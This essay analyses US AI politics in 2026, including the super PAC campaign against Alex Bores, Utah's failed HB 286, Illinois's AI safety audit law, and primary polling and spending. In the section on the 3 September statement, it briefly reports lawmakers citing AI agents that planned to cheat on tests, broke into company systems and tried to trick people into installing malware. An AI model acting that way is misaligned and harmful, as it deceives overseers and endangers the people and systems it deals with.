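Along with Bores's race, lobbying in her own state gave Priestley reason to be nervous. In AP's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026), she said that 166 of Vermont's 482 registered lobbyists had weighed in on her data privacy bill the year before. The governor eventually vetoed the bill. Like many state legislators, Priestley has another full-time job, and she compared the experience to facing "an army of full-time lobbyists".

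Priestley was still worried in August 2026, two months after Bores lost. *Keeping Pace with AI* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a panel at which Priestley called the states "the laboratories of democracy" and said the whole country loses when they are "scared into not being those laboratories". She was answering an argument for a federal framework, and she did not say in the quoted remarks who was scaring the states.

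A week before the primary, Bores wrote that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. No party leader or candidate appears to have confirmed this publicly. Bores did not say which leaders gave the advice or whether the super PAC was the reason. Even if he was right, advice about what to say in a campaign would not show that lawmakers had decided to drop any bills.

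Bores's own statements are weak evidence of whether the warning worked, because they changed with his needs. In April he told AP that if he lost, "that intimidation they're trying on Congress will be successful", which gave people a reason to support him. On primary night in June, after losing, he made the best of the defeat by saying the industry had instead learned "just how ready people are to push back", according to WYSU.

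### Doug Fiefia's campaign in Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, was well placed to hear the warning. He and Priestley lead an AI task force for the Future Caucus, a network of younger state lawmakers, and Bores is a member. Fiefia used to work at Google, first as a salesman and later as the manager of a team that helped companies use an early AI model. He told AP he had concluded that large technology companies were worried about making money and "not doing right for the human race".

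In September 2025, soon after Leading the Future and two Meta-funded super PACs launched, Priestley and Fiefia responded in a joint statement that America would win on AI "by earning public trust, not by steamrolling statehouses" (Jenkins, 2025, *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*).

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target two months later, but Fiefia still sponsored HB 286 in the 2026 session. The bill would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child protection plans, and would have protected employees who reported safety concerns. Axios compared the bill to California's law.

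A Utah House committee passed HB 286 unanimously, but the bill died soon after the White House intervened. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House's one-sentence memo to the state Senate, calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without naming a clause or a legal objection. White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over two weeks. A person with knowledge of the talks told Axios that the officials had offered no change that would make the bill acceptable.

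Fiefia then made AI the centre of his State Senate campaign against the sitting Republican, Daniel McCay. McCay thought HB 286 deserved to fail and told AP that it "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". On 23 April, Leading the Future endorsed McCay and 17 other Republicans running for state legislatures, according to The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative* (2026).

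The group therefore worked against at least one other author of a frontier AI bill besides Bores in 2026, though in Utah it endorsed an opponent instead of announcing a target. It is unclear how much the group spent supporting McCay, if anything, because FEC filings do not cover state races.

Fiefia openly attacked the AI super PACs' money. He won the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, 7,038 to 3,088, according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). He would face a Democrat, Dane Anderson, in November, according to KSL's *2 sitting GOP lawmakers battle each other in Utah Senate primary*. He told Axios that he would keep working on AI if he moved to the Senate.

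McCay's primary loss should not be read as a referendum on AI. In KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026), Utah State University political scientist Damon Cann attributed the result to anger at McCay's part in designing a new state flag, Fiefia's popularity in his House district and a wish for change, and did not mention AI. McCay blamed high prices and a sour public mood, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026). Two other prominent Republican legislators lost their primaries the same night.

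The race is better evidence of how much an attack hurts a candidate. Fiefia had written a frontier AI bill and defied both his party's president and the AI super PACs, and he still won by more than two to one against the candidate Leading the Future endorsed. A legislator in another state could reasonably have found that reassuring. But endorsing an opponent is mild compared with the $8 million in hostile advertising Bores faced, so Fiefia's win is weak evidence of how he would have fared against a similar campaign.

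### The Illinois law

Illinois was one of the four states where Leading the Future had planned to start. In 2026 its legislators passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which in one respect is stricter than the laws of California and New York. The Senate approved it 52 to 5, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, and the House approved it unanimously. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* dates the Senate vote to 21 May and final passage to 29 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, 13 days after Bores lost.

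Digital Policy Alert dates the Illinois bill's introduction to January 2025, before Leading the Future existed. But the final text has the same 72-hour reporting deadline, register of developers and fees to fund the regulator as the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul and its sponsors agreed on in December 2025. The Illinois sponsors therefore probably settled much of the wording after the group had named Bores as its first target.

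Most of the act follows the other two laws, including their thresholds for a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophe. Its fines match New York's, but unlike the New York law, it also protects whistleblowers.

The new element is a yearly outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains how it works:

- From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor with experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
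- The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, though the developer may restrict copying or require the auditor to work on its premises.
- The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any significant failures and assesses the developer's internal controls.
- Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

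Registration begins a year earlier, on 1 January 2027. The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed also lets the public report safety incidents to the state.

This audit resembles the outside review that Bores had cut from the RAISE Act under industry pressure. Illinois legislators put a version of that review into law a year later, which is the best single piece of evidence that the campaign against Bores did not scare lawmakers into backing down.

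The industry was divided over the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April that the company still thought the federal government was well placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could together set "a de facto national direction of travel". Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

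The opposition came mainly from trade groups. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards exist for auditing AI safety. This is a fair practical concern, because Latham & Watkins expects few firms to have both the technical knowledge and the auditing experience.

Jeremy Kudon directs the American Innovators Network, the group backed by Andreessen Horowitz that had also fought the RAISE Act. In *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’* (Reed, 2026), he said the audit requirement in the Illinois act "sets it apart" and called everything else in the act "defensible". Critics also warned of new barriers for start-ups, but no start-up would have to hire an auditor until its yearly revenue exceeded $500 million.

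*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes fierce lobbying against the bill, with Anthropic and OpenAI as exceptions. Their support makes the law weaker evidence of legislators' courage, because even a nervous legislator can comfortably vote for a bill endorsed by two of the largest companies it regulates.

The act is also much milder than the bill for which Leading the Future first attacked Bores. It doesn't ban the release of unsafe models, and its maximum fine is a tenth of the one in the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025. An auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could comply fully and still release something risky. As a next step, he wanted outside experts to evaluate the models themselves.

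Illinois legislators may have left out a release ban because they feared the super PAC. They may just as easily have been copying laws two other governors had already signed, or trying to keep the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. The published accounts give no reason to prefer the first explanation.

### The statement of 3 September

The lead sponsors of all three state laws went further that autumn in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026). The two New Yorkers joined Scott Wiener and the Illinois sponsors, Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen. They cited reports of AI agents planning how to cheat on tests, breaking into companies' systems and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

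The five lawmakers asked the leading AI laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework," under which the companies would negotiate limits on how fast they develop frontier models and outsiders would verify compliance. They wanted the framework to stay in place until safety work had demonstrably overtaken the race for more capable systems. They described it as a supplement to government action, needed because the technology was likely to move faster than legislatures could act.

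A call to slow AI development is far more provocative to Leading the Future's donors than a disclosure law. Vlasto had called Bores part of a "doomer" ecosystem for a much milder position. The signers evidently did not think Bores's defeat required them to be more cautious.

The legislators who signed the statement were unusual because each had already led a frontier AI bill into law and could not easily avoid Leading the Future's attention by keeping quiet. Bores had already lost his race, and Wiener was well ahead in his. The statement also asked companies to act voluntarily and proposed no new legislation. The warning would have had more effect on legislators who had not yet written a first bill, but they would not have been among the signers whether they were frightened or not.

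### Counting the bills

Bill counts avoid this problem in principle, because they cover every legislator who introduced a bill. MultiState, a government affairs firm that tracks state legislation, counted nearly 1,100 AI bills across the 50 states in 2025, according to Jenkins. In April 2026, AP reported more than 1,000 state AI proposals without naming its source.

These figures rule out a general collapse in AI legislation, but they cannot show a small change, because they come from different points in the year and may use different definitions of an AI bill. They also count bills on everything from election deepfakes to chatbots, and only a small share concern frontier safety. If each of the 20 or so specialists in Priestley's group had abandoned one bill out of fear, the 2025 count would have fallen by less than 2 per cent.

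A proper comparison would use one tracker's count of frontier safety bills in both 2025 and 2026, but enacted laws are easier to count. The governors of California and New York each signed one in 2025, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to enact one. A drop from two laws to one is far too small to be meaningful, especially since Illinois added a requirement that the other two lack.

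Even if the number of bills held steady, the threat could have deterred some legislators, because public demand for regulation was high and they might otherwise have introduced many more. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by AP, about eight in ten Americans were concerned about AI, and about three-quarters said government was doing too little to regulate it.

Fear could also have changed what the bills were about. Mukherjee describes lawmakers concentrating on particular uses of AI. Michelle Hinchey, a New York state senator, sponsored a bill requiring larger companies to report how AI affects their hiring, and Joe Hogan, a Pennsylvania representative, introduced one on AI in healthcare. A legislator might choose such subjects over frontier models out of worry about Leading the Future, or because constituents talk more about jobs and medical care than about AI-assisted weapons.

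### Other pressures on the same lawmakers

When state AI bills failed in 2026, the reported cause was usually White House opposition. AP attributed the defeat of Fiefia's bill in Utah and the stalling of bills in Louisiana and Missouri to the Trump administration's resistance.

| State | Bill | Outcome | Pressure on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 after Hochul weakened it | Trade groups, investors, Leading the Future's advertising and Trump's coming executive order |
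| Utah | HB 286 | Died in 2026 | White House memo and conversations with the sponsor |
| Louisiana and Missouri | AI bills | Stalled in 2026 | Trump administration |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | TechNet and American Innovators Network |

The outcomes in the states fit White House pressure much better than fear of the super PAC. Republicans govern all three states where the administration stopped bills, and a Republican president has the most influence over his own party. If attacking Bores in a Democratic primary was meant as a warning, it should have frightened Democrats at least as much as Republicans. Yet the legislature in Illinois, which Democrats control, passed the strictest new law of the year with almost no dissent.

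Florida is the only state where Leading the Future was active around the time a bill failed. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, wanted parental controls on children's use of AI and limits on copying people's likenesses. His bill passed the state Senate easily but failed in the House. On 23 April the group endorsed the House speaker, Daniel Perez, and two other representatives. DeSantis had put AI on the agenda of a special session that month, but Jenkins reported in August that his AI proposals had not passed. The endorsements came after the bill's first defeat, so they did not cause it, and no source reports that they affected the later outcome.

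The prospect of preemption could discourage legislators even without a threat to their seats, because a technical bill takes months to write and Congress could override it. The White House's proposed federal framework would override state laws deemed "too burdensome" but allow some state rules on child protection and copyright, which gives state legislators a practical reason to write bills about children instead of catastrophic risk. Fiefia's HB 286 covered both subjects, and the White House still opposed it.

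For many state legislators, Meta's money was also a more direct threat than Leading the Future's. Jenkins reported that Meta's super PACs were ready to spend $65 million on state-level candidates in 2026, while Leading the Future mostly worked in congressional races. Meta and Google supplied most of the more than $20 million in AI industry money that the Tech Oversight Project had traced to state contests. A legislator who dropped an AI bill that year for fear of an attack might have been thinking of Meta rather than Bores.

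## What the primary result showed about the threat

Micah Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes in the Democratic primary for NY-12 on 23 June 2026. Jack Schlossberg, who had led most of the February polls, finished a distant third.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9 per cent |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9 per cent |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9 per cent |
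| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2 per cent |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1 per cent |
| Three others and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0 per cent |

Bores lost the primary, but nearly three-quarters of voters chose one of the two assemblymen who sponsored the RAISE Act. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Axios noted that he supported a moratorium on building data centres. Lasher won the seat in November, when Democrats also took control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so he will join the majority party.

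### Bores's rise in the polls

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin may be right, but there seems to be no public poll from before the November announcement. The earliest public poll put Bores at 9 per cent in February, after the group had released two advertisements against him.

| Dates (2026) | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
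|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | 9 | 8 | 23 | 16 |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy | 19 | 28 | 20 | 9 |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
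| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | 20 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 12–14 May | GQR | 26 | 23 | 14 | 17 |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 |
| 23 June | Result | 34.9 | 38.9 | 10.9 | 6.1 |

Every pollster except Emerson was a Democratic firm, and some samples were as small as 300 people. Two polls taken in the same week of February put Bores at 11 and 20 per cent, so comparing a firm's polls with its own earlier ones is safer. GQR found Bores rising from 11 to 26 per cent by mid-May, while Hart Research found him almost level, from 19 to 21.

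Both firms also found Lasher rising and Schlossberg falling. Between the first poll and the result, Bores gained 26 points and Lasher gained 31. Leading the Future never mentioned Lasher in its advertising, which makes it harder to credit the attack for Bores's rise.

The polls also predate the heaviest spending. In May, Guardrails Alliance's tracker showed $2.86 million spent against Bores and $4.16 million for him. Think Big therefore spent nearly two-thirds of its $8.16 million total after that count. The last public poll, in mid-May, found a third of voters still undecided.

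### What the spending totals count

Published spending figures for the race range from under $8 million to more than $40 million, mainly because they count different groups. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records that the Leading the Future and Public First networks together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. Subtracting Think Big's $8.16 million leaves about $13.1 million for Public First's side, whose Democratic arm is Jobs and Democracy PAC.

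Stan puts Public First's spending higher, at about $15 million. Adding Think Big's spending brings the total to just over $23 million, which matches what WYSU reported for groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The disagreement of about $2 million is therefore entirely over pro-Bores spending, and none of the three articles gives a breakdown that would explain it.

In *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, Gioino (2026) gives the widest count, which covers all outside money, including the $10 million Michael Bloomberg spent on Lasher's behalf.

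| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $7.6 million | Leading the Future, against Bores | Gioino |
| More than $8.1 million | Leading the Future, against Bores | Stan |
| About $13.1 million | Public First's network, for Bores | Sledge's total minus Think Big's spending |
| About $15 million | Public First's network, for Bores | Stan |
| $21.3 million | Both networks, for and against | Sledge |
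| More than $23 million | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, for and against | WYSU |
| More than $29 million | All AI and technology groups, for and against | WYSU |
| More than $40 million | All outside spending in the race | Gioino |

On primary night Bores said his opponents had spent "over $10 million". Leading the Future had promised to spend that amount, but the filings show about $2 million less. The group's nonprofit arm could have spent more without reporting it, but there is no evidence that it did.

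The filings also show little about who did the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, the network paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies for advertising, consulting and other services. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that these payments conceal which firms the network actually hired. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal, and the FEC has too few members to rule on the complaint.

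### The money that came to Bores's defence

AI and technology groups spent about twice as much helping Bores as Leading the Future spent attacking him. Much of that help was a response to Leading the Future, though some might have come anyway.

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, according to Sledge. Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was an obvious candidate for its support even if no one attacked him, but the amount it spent on him is harder to explain without the attack. WYSU reported that the Public First network had spent $16.6 million on all congressional races by mid-July, so roughly four-fifths of its spending went to Bores. A group that only wanted more supporters of AI regulation in Congress would probably have spread its money more widely.

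Axios found that between April and June, Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First's nonprofit arm and $3.3 million from its main super PAC. Much of the super PAC's money came from Anthropic executives and employees, including $1 million from CEO Dario Amodei. Employees of Google and OpenAI also donated, so some OpenAI staff were funding opposition to a network that their company's president had helped fund.

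Anthropic's corporate donations are harder to trace. Sledge reports that the company gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that none of it went to elections. The $10 million that the nonprofit gave Jobs and Democracy PAC may therefore have come from other, undisclosed donors. But the condition has a limited effect, because a gift that covers a nonprofit's other costs lets it spend more of its remaining money on elections.

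Cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen set up a separate super PAC, You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million supporting Bores. The name suggests that Larsen was responding to Leading the Future, though he does not appear to have explained publicly how he got involved in the race.

Guardrails Alliance was a much smaller addition, with less than $400,000 at the end of June. Democratic organisers founded the super PAC with support from technology workers, partly to fight what they see as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. It is unclear how much, if anything, it spent on Bores.

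This support also drew attacks from Lasher and Schlossberg, who both cited Larsen's money to argue that Bores would be a puppet of the cryptocurrency industry. A later poll that Guardrails Alliance commissioned in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio suggests why such attacks might work. About three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate, according to Bot Mutiny. Guardrails Alliance wanted to discredit Leading the Future, but the finding applies equally to candidates backed by Anthropic's allies.

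### Whether the attack cost Bores the seat

Think Big could have decided the race by persuading about 2,150 people, or 2 per cent of those who voted, to choose Lasher over Bores. It is quite plausible that $8 million of advertising did that, but the margin was so small that several other things could have decided the race too.

Lasher had the strongest local support. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*. Governor Hochul also endorsed him, and two candidates who left the race, Erik Bottcher and Liam Elkind, asked their supporters to vote for him. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) called him "establishment-backed". Bores also had notable supporters, including several large unions and Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the Upper East Side in Congress. But Nadler had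 beaten Maloney in 2022, when redistricting forced them into the same primary, and Lasher inherited Nadler's base on the Upper West Side.

The local results are one hint that the attack hurt Bores. Lasher won many precincts that observers had expected Bores to carry on the Upper East Side, which Bores represented in the Assembly. Bores did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. Older people watch more television, so a successful advertising campaign could have produced this pattern. It could also have arisen because older Democrats were more likely to follow the advice of Nadler and Hochul, or because they saw the advertisements Bloomberg paid for.

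Calvin drew the opposite conclusion, telling Axios that the backlash had "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". WYSU also judged that the advertising, mail and text messages had mostly raised Bores's profile in a crowded field. Annie McDonough of City & State argued that his rivals' attacks showed he was the front-runner.

Calvin's account is right about the attention but doesn't separate the effect of being targeted from the effect of the advertisements. Being a target probably helped Bores, because it brought him press coverage and more than $16 million in outside support. The advertisements may still have lost him votes. If both happened, Leading the Future strengthened Bores by naming him and then had to spend heavily to reverse his gains.

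Another legislator would care less about who gained on balance than about whether the same help would be available next time, and on that point Bores's result is less reassuring than it looks. The two networks spent $50.7 million on all the year's primaries, 42 per cent of it on his race, and few statehouse races could attract close to that much. By the end of June, Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million left between them, while Leading the Future's main committee had $31.5 million. The nonprofit behind Public First may have had more, but a second target that summer could not have counted on as much help as Bores received.

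### Leading the Future after the primary

Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate. When Axios asked about Bores's defeat, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

The group had been much more vocal in March, when three Republicans it supported won primaries in Texas and North Carolina. Its spokesman said it was "proud" to have backed "champions for innovation", according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Calvin took the silence about Bores as a sign that the group knew it had not caused his defeat. A simpler explanation is that the group had little to celebrate, since the winner had also sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted to stop the building of data centres.

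Either way, Leading the Future's silence weakened its warning to other candidates. Molly White had told WYSU that whichever side won would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". The cryptocurrency industry had done this after Katie Porter's defeat. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes AI donors as closely following the crypto industry's example, but Leading the Future did not follow this part of it.

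Leading the Future also did not choose another major target, even though Scott Wiener was on the ballot until November. It could have afforded one, because it finished the election with just over $20 million, according to Stan, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

Leading the Future's general election spending was cautious. Stan, citing WIRED, puts the total at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, where the money could earn a future member's goodwill but was unlikely to change who won. The exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two of the network's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

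In March, Axios reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million on the midterms. In the end, AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million on House and Senate races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He suggested that the New York primary, which had "forced the industry to step away from the limelight", might turn out to be the story of AI money in 2026.

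The primary may have mattered less than it seems. The industry was so unpopular that it had reason to keep its name out of close races whatever happened to Bores. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and feared for their jobs. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

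Some of the funders also lost enthusiasm. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported on 1 October that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give the network a second $25 million. A few days later, Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded that the industry's political spending was failing. A spokesman for Public First, a rival group, went further and said that Leading the Future's "biggest backers are walking away", but Brockman is the only large donor he could clearly have meant.

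For a state legislator weighing the risk of an AI bill, these retreats matter at least as much as the result in Manhattan. Leading the Future had shown it would spend $8 million against a single opponent, but by November it had also shown it might not do so again, and one of its two largest original funders had stepped back.

### Bores after the primary

Bores lost his chance to vote in Congress but kept much of the attention. Bot Mutiny reports that he told Sledge the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

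On 15 September Bores launched a nonprofit called Who Decides with Anna Myers, his former chief of staff. Gioino reported that it had already raised $10 million, more than Think Big had spent to defeat him, and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027. Bores wants to bring together advocacy groups that Democrats already trust, help them develop their own positions on AI, and agree on a minimum set of policies before the 2028 presidential election. He does not plan to compete with Leading the Future on advertising. The nonprofit will work in 11 battleground states through organisations already active there. Its model is the coalition of 55 organisations that supported the RAISE Act.

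Bores said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary. He said another 16 members of Congress had done so in the week after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Bores reported these numbers himself, and calling him doesn't commit a politician to a policy. All the callers were Democrats, but a federal AI law would almost certainly need Republican votes to pass the Senate.
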